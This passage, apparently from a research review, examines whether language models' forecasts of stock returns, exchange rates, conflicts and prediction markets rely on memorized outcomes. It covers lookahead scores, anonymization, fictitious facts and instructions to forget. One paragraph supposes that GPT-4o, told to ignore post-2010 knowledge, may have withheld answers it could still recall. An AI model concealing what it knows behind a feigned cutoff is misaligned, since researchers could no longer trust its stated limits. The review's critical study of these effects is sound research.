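In the June version, Gao and colleagues answer the salience objection by comparing their results with those for 2024. They argue that if LAP merely reflected salience, the interaction would persist at least partly after the cutoff. In both tests the interaction was no longer statistically significant, which they take as evidence that it had come from memory. They report no results with an adjusted LAP, matched cases or wrong dates.

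This evidence is weak because LAP fell almost to zero for headlines in 2024, with an average of about 0.000007 and a standard deviation of about 0.000006. Differences in fame among companies could now appear in LAP only as differences of a few millionths. With so little variation in LAP, a regression can hardly measure how the signal's effect changes with it. The estimated interaction was about 10,000 per unit of LAP, with a 95% interval from roughly −8,600 to 29,000, which includes both zero and the earlier value of 0.16.

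In the table's standardised figures, one standard deviation of LAP added 0.058 points to the signal's effect in 2024, almost as much as before the cutoff, and for capital spending it added more than before. Neither estimate is statistically significant, because the 2024 samples are small. Gao and colleagues call the huge coefficients numerical artifacts of the tiny variation in LAP. They may be right, but those tiny differences could still rank companies by how familiar the model is with them. It is unclear from these data whether the pattern continued after the cutoff.

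One result suggests that LAP contains something other than memory of outcomes. Companies with a slightly higher LAP in 2024 had significantly higher capital spending (*t* = 2.9), although the model couldn't have trained on those outcomes. The 2024 regression compared different companies within an industry, rather than each company with its own average, so LAP may have picked up lasting differences between companies. The main regressions allow each company its own average outcome, but they don't allow the signal to predict outcomes better for some companies than for others. An interaction with fame would reflect that difference in predictive power.

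The signal's own effect also suggests that something besides memory changed at the cutoff. If recall had supplied a third of the effect on returns, the effect should have fallen from 0.21 to about 0.14 points in 2024, but it rose to 0.44. This is good evidence that the model can extract useful information from headlines without remembering what happened next. It also means that 2024 differed from the earlier years in other ways, such as the kinds of headline or the market's reaction to them, and those differences could have changed the interaction too.

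LAP also did not fall suddenly at the cutoff. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) give average LAP for the headlines by year in their slides for the ABFER meeting, *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*.

| Year | Average LAP |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.54 |
| 2020 | 0.88 |
| 2021 | 0.39 |
| 2022 | 0.18 |
| 2023 | 0.016 |
| 2024 | 0.000 |

Almost all the decline in LAP came before the December 2023 cutoff. This fits the earlier evidence that training text contains less about recent events. Slides on the Bank of England's website (2025) report a similar pattern for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose errors in recalling economic statistics grew for quarters close to its cutoff, though the sample was small. A gradual decline is consistent with memory, but comparing the months just before and after the cutoff is nearly useless because LAP was already close to zero by then.

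News volume would make a better test because it continues to vary after the cutoff. A researcher could count the articles about each company in the month before a headline and estimate how much the signal's effect rises with coverage, separately for the periods before and after the cutoff. If the effect also rose with coverage in 2024, recall could not explain that part of the pattern. Subtracting the 2024 increase from the increase before the cutoff would give a difference-in-differences estimate of recall's contribution, under the usual assumption that the pattern would otherwise have stayed the same.

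The test would need more data than the 2024 sample provides. If the effect per standard deviation were again 0.067 points and the precision per headline were the same as in 2024, a study would need about 39,000 headlines, or around five years' worth at the 2024 rate, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. By December 2026, almost three years of headlines from after Llama 3.3's cutoff existed, so a study with more news sources might already be feasible.

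### Scores of how familiar a text looks

*Membership inference* is the task of determining whether a text was in a model's training data. Most methods use the probabilities that the model assigns to the text's tokens. One of them, Min-K%, averages the logarithms of the lowest probabilities, on the theory that a text the model trained on will contain fewer tokens with very low probabilities. In finance, researchers might use such scores to identify forecasts that rely on memory, without asking the model about each outcome.

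In *MemGuard-Alpha*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested five of these methods on seven open models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They wrote 42,800 prompts about 50 large American companies, with dates from January 2019 to June 2024. The models had training cutoffs between October 2019 and March 2024, so many dates fell within some models' training periods but not others'. The researchers checked whether the methods' scores could show which models had trained on text from a given date.

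The researchers measured success by AUC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen case from within a training period above one from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. The raw scores had an AUC of up to 0.99, but they mostly reflected differences between models rather than what each model had memorized. The newer models tended to be larger and to assign higher probabilities to almost any text. When the researchers adjusted for each model's usual scores, the AUC fell to between 0.487 and 0.537.

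One model, TinyLlama, still seemed to separate dates before its cutoff from later ones, with an AUC of 0.93. When Roy and colleagues kept only dates within three months of the cutoff, the AUC fell to 0.38. They argue that memorization should be easiest to detect near the cutoff, because the prompts differ in little except whether the model could have seen the outcomes. But the low LAP values for 2023 suggest that it may be harder to detect there, because a model may have memorized very little from the months just before its cutoff. Even so, the drop in AUC suggests that much of the original separation came from gradual changes over the years rather than from memory.

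The study's first version, from March 2026, reported that filtering out supposedly memorized forecasts improved a trading strategy's risk-adjusted return by 49%. The revised version withdraws that result. The original calculation omitted trading costs for the proposed strategy and treated dates about three weeks apart as consecutive days. With these errors corrected, dropping the weakest model worked better than any of the filters.

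A combined score in the study was also flawed because it included the time between the prompt's date and the model's cutoff. That gap by definition shows whether the date falls within the training period, so the score had a perfect AUC of 1. LAP avoids this error because it isn't calculated from the cutoff. LAP also tests recall of the outcome itself, whereas a membership score may only show that the wording is familiar.

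The negative findings apply to small models and to prompts that the researchers wrote from templates rather than took from the training text, so there may have been little memorization to find. Roy and colleagues also cite a more direct test, which compared models trained only on text from before each forecast date with a much larger ordinary model. Both produced similar risk-adjusted returns from financial news, so recall probably added little to that result. Repeating this comparison on the headlines with the highest LAP would be useful.

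### Exchange rates and models with different cutoffs

*AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (Izadyar, 2026) used GPT-4o to interpret 174,820 releases of economic data, such as inflation and employment figures, for ten major currencies. Izadyar gave the model the new figure, the previous one and the forecast, but no date, and asked whether the news would strengthen or weaken the currency. Izadyar then calculated an index for each currency, the share of positive answers minus the share of negative ones. Buying currencies with a high index and selling those with a low one was profitable between 2001 and 2024.

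To check for recall, Izadyar compared GPT-4o (cutoff October 2023) with GPT-3.5 (cutoff September 2021). If GPT-4o recalled currency movements from the two years between those dates, the models should differ more in that period than before it. The difference-in-differences estimate was only 0.01, with a standard error of 0.02.

But the regression compared the average value of the index, not how well it predicted returns. Suppose GPT-4o's memory raised the index by 0.2 for currencies that later rose and lowered it by 0.2 for those that fell. With equal numbers of each, the average would stay the same and the estimate would be zero, however much the model recalled. A better regression would test whether GPT-4o's advantage over GPT-3.5 in predicting returns was larger in those two years than in the earlier period. With nine exchange rates and about 25 months, it might still miss a small effect.

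The correlation between the two models' indices is more informative, since recall by only one model should make their judgments diverge. It averaged 0.82 in both periods across the nine currencies other than the dollar. This suggests that recall played little part, which is plausible because the prompts contained no exact dates. When Izadyar asked GPT-4o to guess the year of each release, it was right only about 5% of the time.

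GPT-4o did recall some currency movements when asked directly. Izadyar named a currency and a month, asked whether the currency had strengthened or weakened, and built an imaginary portfolio from the answers. The portfolio made almost no money before 2008 or after the October 2023 training cutoff, and did best during the 2008 financial crisis. Izadyar attributes this to the amount of text about the crisis. However, currencies also moved a lot in 2008, so the same accuracy would have earned more than in a quiet year. As with LAP, the share of correct directions would be a better measure of recall than the return.

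This portfolio is still a useful check on the main strategy. Its returns were negatively related to the strategy's, whereas both should have made money at the same times if the strategy relied on remembered currency movements. The strategy also remained profitable after adjustment for the remembered movements. These results are better evidence against recall than the comparison of the two models, though the strategy could still depend on memories that the month-by-month question didn't elicit.

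### Recall of economic statistics

In *Total Recall?*, a study for the US Federal Reserve, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for quarterly economic figures going back to the 1940s. It gave fairly accurate values for unemployment and inflation. Its figures for growth in GDP and industrial production followed booms and recessions but missed many quarter-to-quarter changes.

Media salience seems unlikely to explain this difference, since GDP is among the most widely reported economic statistics. A simpler explanation is that unemployment and annual inflation usually change slowly, so a rough memory is often close enough, as it can be with company revenue. Comparisons of recall for famous and obscure items should therefore match the items on how much the outcome varies.

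Crane and colleagues also looked for recall in the model's errors. They argue that high accuracy alone isn't strong evidence of recall, because a capable model might forecast well without it. They tested whether the model's estimate for one quarter moved towards the following quarter's figure, after adjusting for what forecasters had expected. An estimate based only on information available at the time should not reflect a later surprise. They found suggestive evidence that the model's estimates did, even when they instructed it to ignore later information.

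The model also confused the first published GDP figure with later revisions, whichever one the researchers asked for. The release dates it gave for government statistics were often wrong by a few days. As a result, on a typical day in the past, there was a good chance that it treated at least one major statistic as public before its release.

These errors suggest that a model's memory of later events can affect a forecast even when it doesn't recall the specific outcome. For example, Llama 3.3 might answer "unknown" when asked about a company's shares on one day in March 2020, yet judge that day's headlines more pessimistically because its training data covered how the pandemic developed. LAP would be near zero, and the forecast would be treated as free of recall in the regression.

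## Forecasts of armed conflicts and other news events

An event's fame can affect a model's forecasts even when the model could not have read the outcome. Nemkova's study of armed conflicts shows how large this effect can be, though its purpose was to find out whether models forecast neglected wars worse than heavily reported ones. Nemkova studied this because humanitarian organisations are considering using models for early warning.

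### Articles per conflict event

For each of 22 countries, Nemkova divided the number of GDELT news articles by the number of conflict events in ACLED (Armed Conflict Location and Event Data), a database of political violence and protests. For January 2020 to February 2026, this *attention ratio* ranged from 0.29 articles per event for Myanmar to 63.9 for Israel. Nemkova classed the seven countries with ratios of up to 2 as under-covered, the 11 with ratios between 2 and 10 as mid-covered, and the four with higher ratios (Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland) as over-covered.

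The ratio is a questionable proxy for exposure. Ukraine had the most articles of any country, 1.1 million, but is classed as having medium coverage because it also had the most conflict events. Poland and Belarus rank high largely because they had so little conflict. The ratio therefore partly measures how peaceful a country is, and peacefulness also affects how often violence there escalates.

### The escalation question

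Nemkova asked Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o whether deaths from conflict in a country would exceed 130% of their recent level over a 30-day period. The prompt contained only the country's name and the period.

The published results cover the last 30 of each country's 74 months of data (about 40%), from September 2023 to February 2026, for a total of 660 cases across all countries. Of these months, 28 came after GPT-4o's cutoff (October 2023) and 26 after Llama's (December 2023), so neither model could have recalled most of the outcomes.

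For comparison, Nemkova trained a logistic regression on the earlier months. It used eleven features describing the previous 30 days of violence, such as the number of deaths and whether the trend was rising, but not the country's name. A simpler method predicted escalation every time.

The study scores each method by F1. If *P* is the share of predicted escalations that happened and *S* is the share of actual escalations that the method predicted, then

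F1 = 2*PS* / (*P* + *S*).

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one that never correctly predicts an escalation scores 0.

| Method | Under-covered (53 of 210 cases escalated) | Mid-covered (74 of 330) | Over-covered (5 of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict escalation | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 |
| Regression | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 |
| GPT-4o | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 |
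| Llama 3.3 with event counts | 0.342 | 0.212 | 0.150 |
| GPT-4o with event counts | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.188 |

F1 scores are hard to compare across tiers because they depend on how common escalation is. If a share *b* of cases escalate, always predicting escalation gives an F1 of 2*b* / (1 + *b*), which is 0.40 when *b* is 25% and 0.08 when it is 4%. This dependence explains much of Llama's apparent decline from the first column to the last.

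### The same answer every month

Llama predicted escalation in all 210 under-covered cases, and GPT-4o predicted it in none of the 120 over-covered ones. Nemkova's results for individual countries imply that this rigidity was more general. Llama gave the same answer in all 30 months for 18 of the 22 countries, and GPT-4o did so for 14. Both models always predicted no escalation in Lebanon, where violence escalated in eight of the months. Llama always predicted escalation in Ukraine, where it happened in three months. Llama also predicted escalation in Israel every month, while GPT-4o never did.

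Nemkova concludes that the models categorise conflicts instead of forecasting them, and the evidence supports this for these prompts. A model that recalled monthly death tolls would change its answer from month to month, while one that relied on a general impression of a country as violent or stable would give the same answer each time. Nemkova also reports that these tendencies held across all 74 months. Most of those months came before the cutoffs, so the models seem to have relied little on recall of outcomes even when it was possible.

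### A steep gradient without recall

The published figures can also be converted into accuracy, the share of all cases that a method got right.

| Method | Under-covered | Mid-covered | Over-covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% | 61% | 96% |
| Llama 3.3 | 25% | 47% | 70% |
| Always predict no escalation | 75% | 78% | 96% |

GPT-4o's accuracy rises by 60 percentage points from the least covered countries to the most covered. Little of this salience gradient can reflect recall, since nearly all the outcomes came after the model's cutoff. A forecaster who always predicted no escalation would show about 21 of the 60 points, because escalation was rarer in the over-covered countries. The rest arises because the model tended to predict escalation in places known for violence, where it was usually wrong.

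GPT-4o had its lowest F1 score, zero, in the over-covered countries, but that score is based on only five escalations, four in Iran and one in Israel. If the model had correctly predicted one of them and made no false predictions, its F1 would have been 0.33.

A difference-in-differences estimate would remove much of this problem. It would need no new data, because Nemkova also asked both models the same question for the first 44 months, which ended in August 2023, before either model's cutoff. The estimate would probably be small, since the models' answers changed little over time.

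### What the regression knew

Across all 660 cases, the regression had an F1 of 0.402, compared with 0.374 for Llama and 0.333 for GPT-4o. Nemkova takes this as evidence that the models failed to use an available signal, but their prompts contained no data on recent violence. The regression had the previous month's deaths, including the baseline used to define escalation, and had trained on 968 earlier cases. A human expert given only "Somalia, March 2025" would have struggled too. The regression's success shows that recent violence helps predict escalation, but it doesn't show that the models reason badly about recent violence.

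Nemkova then added three months of event counts to the prompts. Overall F1 fell to 0.252 for Llama and 0.168 for GPT-4o. However, the counts were of events rather than deaths, and they ended before the 30 days that the regression used.

Despite the fall in F1, Llama's forecasts improved slightly in the under-covered countries. Without the counts, it had predicted escalation every time. With them, it predicted escalation in 40% of the months when violence escalated and 31% of the months when it didn't, so it had begun to tell them apart. In the mid-covered countries, its forecasts got worse. Adding the counts reduced its rate of predicting escalation from 74% to 24% in the months when violence escalated, and from 61% to 30% in the months when it didn't.

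Results for Myanmar, the least covered country, varied greatly with the prompt. Given the event counts, GPT-4o predicted escalation for five months, including all three in which it happened. In *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, Nemkova and Indukuri (2026) gave Llama much fuller evidence, including conflict statistics and other statistical models' predictions, and asked about the next two weeks. Llama failed to predict any escalation in Myanmar in any of three runs. Its F1 rose to 0.353 when it identified the main source of uncertainty and then followed an instruction suited to it, such as adjusting for regional conditions. Choosing the type of uncertainty at random raised F1 almost as much, to 0.316. Poor forecasts about a country with little coverage are therefore weak evidence of how much the model learned about it in training.

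### Newer models

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 date from 2024, and no published study seems to have repeated the attention-ratio comparison on models from 2026. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the Middle East conflict that began in February 2026, after the models' training cutoffs. The study supplied news published before each of 11 turning points and asked 42 questions about what would follow. The models' forecasts shifted from rapid containment towards a long period of attrition as the war developed, so the models did not simply repeat a fixed view of the region, at least when the prompt included current news.

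The models' forecasts scored an average of 0.79 on economic questions and 0.67 on questions about political signals and leadership. The score is 1 minus the average gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so always answering 50% would score 0.5. This method also rewards overconfidence. If an event has an 80% chance of happening, a forecast of 100% has an expected score of 0.80, while a forecast of 80% has an expected score of only 0.68. Because the study covers one very famous war, it can't show whether the models would do worse on an obscure one.

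*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested four Claude models and two older Qwen models on 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. The models were given no news or other context. The paper measured each question's prominence by the amount of money traded on it. None of the Claude models did worse on prominent questions than on obscure ones when the questions were resolved by the end of 2024, but all four did when the questions were resolved from 30 June 2025. The paper concludes that prominent events are easy when a model could have memorized them and hard when they are new.

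This looks like the pattern recall would produce, but one of the Qwen models showed the same change. Its cutoff was October 2023, and the study places both periods after that date, although the market records go back to 2021, so a few of the earlier questions may predate the cutoff. If the model could not have seen the outcomes in either period, the prominent questions probably became harder relative to the obscure ones for a reason other than recall. Trading volume may be related to difficulty, since people have more reason to bet against each other when a result is in doubt.

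The dates also fit some of the Claude models poorly. The study lists a cutoff of January 2026 for Sonnet 4.6, so that model may have trained on many of the supposedly unseen outcomes. Such training would make the measured change too small, whereas a shift in difficulty could make it too large.

### Which past events models remember

Salience also differs between subjects, but a widely reported subject can include outcomes that few people wrote about. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) introduced Prophet Arena, a test based on questions from the prediction market Kalshi. In one experiment, they asked models to recall the outcomes of 100 events from before October 2023, which was before all the models' cutoffs.

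The models recalled entertainment events most reliably. They did poorly on weather and politics, and often gave false answers about events they reported recognising. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash were wrong about almost all the events they reported remembering in those two categories. GPT-5 was right about every economics and politics event it reported remembering.

Regulators restricted Kalshi's election markets in 2023, so the sample included political questions such as what Joe Biden's average approval rating would be on 30 August. Politics is widely covered, but counting mentions of Biden would greatly overstate a model's exposure to that day's figure.

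A model's recall could be imprecise even when its answer was correct. When asked for the number one song on the Billboard chart on 13 July 2023, Gemini correctly named Olivia Rodrigo's "Vampire" but took the answer from the chart dated 15 July. The same imprecision could produce a wrong answer about a figure that changes daily.

### Identifying leaked questions from the answers

A researcher can look for forecasts that seem too good instead of asking about memory directly. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. Spiro flagged 27.1% of the questions as probably leaked because all three models gave the correct outcome a probability above 95%.

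Without those questions, the models' Brier scores worsened from 0.183 to 0.242 for GPT-4o, from 0.161 to 0.212 for Claude and from 0.182 to 0.248 for Gemini. Some worsening was inevitable because the criterion removes only confident, correct answers, so even a forecaster with no memory of the outcomes would score worse.

Some of the flagged questions were probably easy. Without them, the Metaculus community's score also worsened, from 0.084 to 0.100, which implies an average of about 0.04 on the flagged questions. People made those forecasts before the outcomes were known, so leaked answers can't explain their accuracy. It would help to count the questions on which all three models were equally confident but wrong. If there were many, extreme confidence would be poor evidence of leakage.

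The criterion can also miss leaked questions, since one model may recall an outcome that the others don't, or may hedge despite recalling it. In a salience study, dropping the flagged questions could flatten or even reverse the gradient. If models recall famous outcomes more often, the filter would remove more famous questions than obscure ones and lower accuracy on the remaining questions most for the famous group. Reporting results with and without the flagged questions would show how much the conclusion depends on them.

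### Differences between subjects after the cutoff

Forecasting accuracy can vary widely by topic even when models have seen none of the outcomes. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on questions from January to July 2025, chosen to fall after the models' training cutoffs. Without news in the prompt, the models got 84% to 88% of the geopolitics questions right but only 40% to 56% of the finance questions.

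With 25 questions per subject, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 13 to 20 points, so the exact gap is uncertain. The accuracy figures are still more reliable than the study's Brier scores. GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right but had a Brier score of 0.40. The worst possible score at that accuracy is about 0.34 if a model's probabilities agree with its yes-or-no answers. The calculation may have treated confidence in a "no" answer as the probability of "yes".

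The gap between subjects is plausible anyway. One finance question was whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on a given day, when it was trading near 6,000. The answer to such a question can be close to a coin toss, however much people write about the index. Researchers therefore need to match famous and obscure items by subject too.

Adding news improved all four models' forecasts on finance, but made three of the four worse on entertainment and three worse on technology. One question asked whether applications for MATS would open in March. A model correctly took this to mean an academic programme until it received news about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials. More coverage can therefore make a forecast worse if most of it is about something else.

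*ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) saved results from different search services for 150 prediction-market questions that opened in September 2026, then gave them to four models released before that date. Switching search services changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the models. When a model did much worse than the market, missing public information accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading the evidence did. Famous events may therefore be easier to forecast simply because a search finds more about them.

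Researchers can use market prices to adjust for differences in question difficulty. In Prophet Arena's live test, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.179 to 0.128 when Yang and colleagues cut the share of sports questions to a quarter. The market's score also improved, from 0.188 to 0.149, so most of GPT-5's gain came from easier questions. A salience study could measure each model's advantage over the market separately for famous and obscure questions.

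## Removing names, dates and familiar answers to test for recall

If recall causes a salience gradient, preventing recall should flatten it. In the formula *r* + (1 − *r*) × *a*, blocking recall completely sets *r*, the share of outcomes recalled, to zero, so only the difference in *a*, the accuracy without recall, remains. Researchers have tried hiding names and dates, telling models to ignore what they know, changing the facts or the answers, and training models only on old text. Most of these methods also change *a*, because they remove useful background or make the questions harder, and some fail to prevent much of the recall.

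### Headlines without company names

In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) asked GPT-3.5 whether headlines were good or bad for a company's shares. They then replaced the company's name and products with "Blahblahblah" and asked again. They simulated buying shares after good news and selling them after bad news, both before the model's September 2021 cutoff and in the 15 months after it.

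Before the cutoff, the anonymized headlines did better than the originals. The researchers had expected the opposite, since the model might remember what the shares did after the original headlines. Anonymizing headlines collected from the web, which covered many smaller companies, raised the average daily return from 0.25% to 0.31%. For Thomson Reuters headlines about companies in the S&P 500, the return rose from 0.11% to 0.14%. Only the second difference was statistically significant.

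Glasserman and Lin attribute this to a *distraction effect*, in which general knowledge of a company interferes with reading the headline. For example, a model might label the announcement of a Google earnings date as good news because its training data showed that Google did well that year. The average loss was 2.4% on web headlines that the model misjudged with the name but rated neutral without it, and 1.0% in the reverse case. Familiarity can therefore hurt performance, and a gradient may be flat because recall and distraction cancel out.

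According to the paper, distraction is strongest for large companies, which the model has the most information about, but the evidence is mixed. Before the cutoff, anonymizing raised returns by 29% for the larger companies and 23% for the smaller ones, but the smaller ones gained more in percentage points. After the cutoff, anonymizing still seemed to help with the larger companies, but the result was borderline significant.

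The masking was also incomplete. One anonymized headline still mentioned "Halo Infinite", a video game that easily identifies Microsoft.

### Information lost with the names

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, found the opposite with newer models. They asked GPT-4o-mini to estimate the likelihood of a credit downgrade from transcripts of earnings calls held after its training cutoff. The model predicted downgrades better from the original transcripts than from anonymized ones. The outcomes could not have been in its training data, so anonymizing the transcripts must have removed useful information.

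They illustrate this with a layoff of 10,000 people, which suggests deeper trouble at a failing retailer but may suggest good cost control at a profitable technology company. Once the company's name and the number are removed, the two announcements look the same. Restoring either the numbers or the names of companies and people recovered more of the lost signal than restoring places did. About 41% of the loss arose because the model relied on different evidence, and the rest because it judged the same passage differently.

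A fall in accuracy after masking is therefore not proof of recall. To look for recall more directly, Wu and colleagues added calls from the year before the cutoff and fitted the regression

*Y* = *d*₀ + *d*₁*S* + *d*₂*P* + *d*₃(*S* × *P*) + error,

where *Y* is the outcome, *S* is the model's score and *P* is 1 for calls before the cutoff. If recall helped, the score would predict outcomes better before the cutoff and *d*₃ would be positive. It was close to zero for both the original and the anonymized transcripts. However, models tend to have memorized little from the last year before a cutoff, so this period gives recall little chance to appear.

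Masking has less effect when the text contains everything needed for the answer. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (Arvin, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 5,314 passages from American court opinions, each with five possible summaries of a cited case's ruling. After another model replaced the case names and citations with invented ones, GPT-4o's average F1 score across the five answer positions fell only from 0.744 to 0.728, and 88% of its answers stayed the same.

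This is fairly good evidence that GPT-4o did not depend on case names. It is weaker evidence that the model did not recall the passages, because the edits changed only about 10% of the text and left the legal argument and the answer choices intact, so a model that had memorized an opinion could still recognize it. Arvin also didn't compare famous cases with obscure ones.

Some answers may change for reasons unrelated to names. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) describes scores that changed even when the software found no names to replace, and improvements that happened by chance. Researchers should therefore ask the original questions twice and measure how often the answers differ.

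### Working out what the researchers hid

Masking also fails if the model can identify the subject from other details. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, numbers, places and dates from the opening statements of earnings calls, then asked GPT-4o to identify the company and date. In one statement, the remaining clues included a "Retail Division" and "design centers". The model correctly identified the company as Ethan Allen, a furniture company, and the date as the first quarter of 2018.

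The table shows how often it succeeded for companies of different sizes, using calls from before its cutoff.

| Companies | Correct company | Correct year | Correct quarter and year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 100% | 96% | 93% |
| Large | 66% | 45% | 8% |
| Medium | 41% | 40% | 7% |
| Small | 31% | 33% | 6% |

Masking therefore works worst for famous companies, where recall is likely to be greatest. Suppose a model recalls 50% of outcomes for large companies and 10% for small ones, and gets 60% of the rest right. Recall contributes 16 points to the salience gradient. If identifying the company is enough to trigger recall, masking at the rates in the table would still leave about 12 of those points. If recall also requires identifying the exact quarter, only about 1 point would remain.

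Companies are harder to identify from short texts. GPT-4o named the right company from a single anonymized headline 7.5% of the time for the largest tenth of companies, compared with 1.4% for random guesses. When given at least ten headlines about a company from the same month, it identified 56% of the largest companies and 9% of the smallest.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also had the model rewrite headlines as abstract statements about economic effects, such as higher revenue from a new market, before masking them. The model still identified Apple 46% of the time for headlines from before the cutoff and 39% for those after it. The similar rates suggest it recognised the kind of company, or guessed Apple often, without needing to remember the event.

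Recall also depended on company size when GPT-4o was asked directly about share prices. For the ten years before the cutoff, it gave the correct direction for 80% of monthly price changes at the largest fifth of companies and 49% at the smallest fifth. After the cutoff, the figures were 46% and 30%. The gap fell from 31 points to 17, which is what recall would produce, although the later figures exclude many months for which the model refused to answer.

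Adding the previous two months' prices to the prompt improved many of the answers. The paper treats this as a sign that context can bring out more memories. But with those prices, the model got the direction right 72% to 76% of the time for dates after the cutoff, about as often as for dates before it, so better accuracy with context need not involve recall.

Numerical data are easier to anonymize than prose. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had language models trade Chinese shares using only prices and quantities calculated from them. The researchers could hide the stock codes, the dates or both. Ten other models tried to identify the hidden companies and dates, and the best named the right company in five guesses 10.2% of the time. That is about six times the chance rate for an index of 300 companies, but no model identified both the company and the approximate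 date more than 1.5% of the time.

In one test, the prompt contained little more than a list of stock codes. The model traded when the codes were real, losing a median of 0.16%, and kept all its money in cash when they were hidden. The real codes led it to trade but apparently didn't give it useful memories of later prices. When it could look up market data, hiding the codes and dates changed its median return only from −2.11% to −1.83%.

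*SocietyBench* (2026) takes a similar approach to news events. It replaces names and moves every date in a story by the same random amount, so the intervals between events stay correct. Restoring the real names and dates improved the models' calibration score by an average of only 1.0 point. Either the names and dates helped little, or the models still recognised some of the stories without them. One story, about the forced sale or ban of TikTok, may be easy to identify without the name.

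### Names in texts that lack evidence

Models may use their memory mainly when the prompt doesn't contain the answer. Wang and Song (2026) wrote short texts about ordinary people but gave those people the names of 995 of the most viewed people on English Wikipedia (*When the Text Is Silent*). They asked three models to label each person's occupation using only the text, then repeated the test with invented names.

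When a text used a celebrity's name but stated a conflicting occupation, no model gave the celebrity's real one. When a text mentioned no occupation, GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the real one 17 percentage points more often for famous names than for invented ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never supplied it. Masking the name removed the effect, as did adding a sentence warning that the person might only share a name with somebody famous.

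The effect was 31 points for people who had received sustained attention and 7 points for those whose page views came from a single month. It did not clearly differ by total page views, probably because everyone in the sample was very famous. All three models recognised more than 92% of them.

Promising GPT-5.6 Luna a bonus for giving specific answers raised the effect from 17 to 29 points. Making a model choose between two answers removes differences in how readily it guesses, but may also make it rely more on recall. Prompts should therefore contain enough evidence for a model to reason from.

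### Telling a model to forget

Telling a model to ignore later events leaves the question itself unchanged. Li, Wang and colleagues tested such an instruction in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), using nine models and 477 questions from Metaculus. About 200 of the questions had resolved before every model's cutoff, and 276 had resolved after all the cutoffs. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 2023. If the instruction worked, the models should have done no better on the earlier questions, whose outcomes they had probably seen, than on the later ones.

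The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in Brier scores, and part of the rest could exist because the later questions were harder. A comparison of DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 on questions from the last quarter of 2024 tests this explanation, because that quarter fell before DeepSeek's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On questions that neither model could have seen, DeepSeek was slightly worse, at 0.23 compared with 0.21. Adjusting for that difference gives DeepSeek an advantage of about 0.09 on the 2024 questions. The questions' difficulty can't explain this advantage, though some of it may come from more recent background knowledge.

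The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that recall of heavily covered events is harder to suppress, though they didn't measure coverage, and difficulty may have changed differently in the two subjects. If they are right, telling a model to forget could make a salience gradient steeper. For example, if a model recalls 80% of famous outcomes and 40% of obscure ones, and the instruction suppresses 33% of the famous recall and 91% of the obscure, recall falls to 54% and 4%. The difference grows from 40 points to 50.

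Reading the model's reasoning doesn't solve this problem. Among models trained for extended reasoning, 98.8% of the written reasoning referred to nothing after the stated date. Yet these models had a larger remaining gap than the others (0.097 compared with 0.067).

The wording and position of the instruction also matter. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that GPT-4o did not follow a 2010 limit when it appeared only in the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. When they repeated the limit in the user's message, the model refused to answer for 38 of 51 later quarters and got 9 of the other 13 right. This looks more like forgetting, but the model could also have been withholding answers it could still recall.

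*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested simulated cutoffs on several kinds of knowledge and found them promising but limited. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) improved on these cutoffs with recall-based prompts. The gains were largest when the knowledge to be ignored was only causally related to the question.

### Familiar stories with fictitious facts

Researchers can also change the facts so that a remembered answer becomes wrong. For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects and wrote 12 questions about each. They made ten fictitious versions of each article by replacing its names, numbers and dates. Rules kept the facts consistent so that, for example, the dead and injured still added up to the stated number of casualties.

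The replacements change the correct answer to some questions, while for others they change only the surrounding facts. If unfamiliar names merely made an article harder to read, accuracy should fall by about the same amount on both kinds of question.

Accuracy fell significantly for all nine models, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points, on reasoning questions whose answers changed. On those whose answers stayed the same, only three models did significantly worse, and the changes ranged from a fall of 6.0 points to a rise of 1.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 7.8 points when the answers changed and 1.7 when they didn't, so difficulty in reading strange names doesn't explain most of its loss, although the two sets of questions may differ in other ways.

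Tighidet and colleagues also checked whether the models' wrong answers about the fictitious articles matched the facts in the original articles. On reasoning questions, only 1.0% to 3.2% of wrong answers did, so the models rarely ignored the text and repeated a remembered answer.

The low rate shows that recall rarely overrides the text in the fictitious articles, but it doesn't rule out recall in the original articles or show how often it helped there. The text of an original article matches the model's memory, so the model could use either or check one against the other. In a fictitious article, the model may detect the mismatch, rely on the text and make an ordinary mistake.

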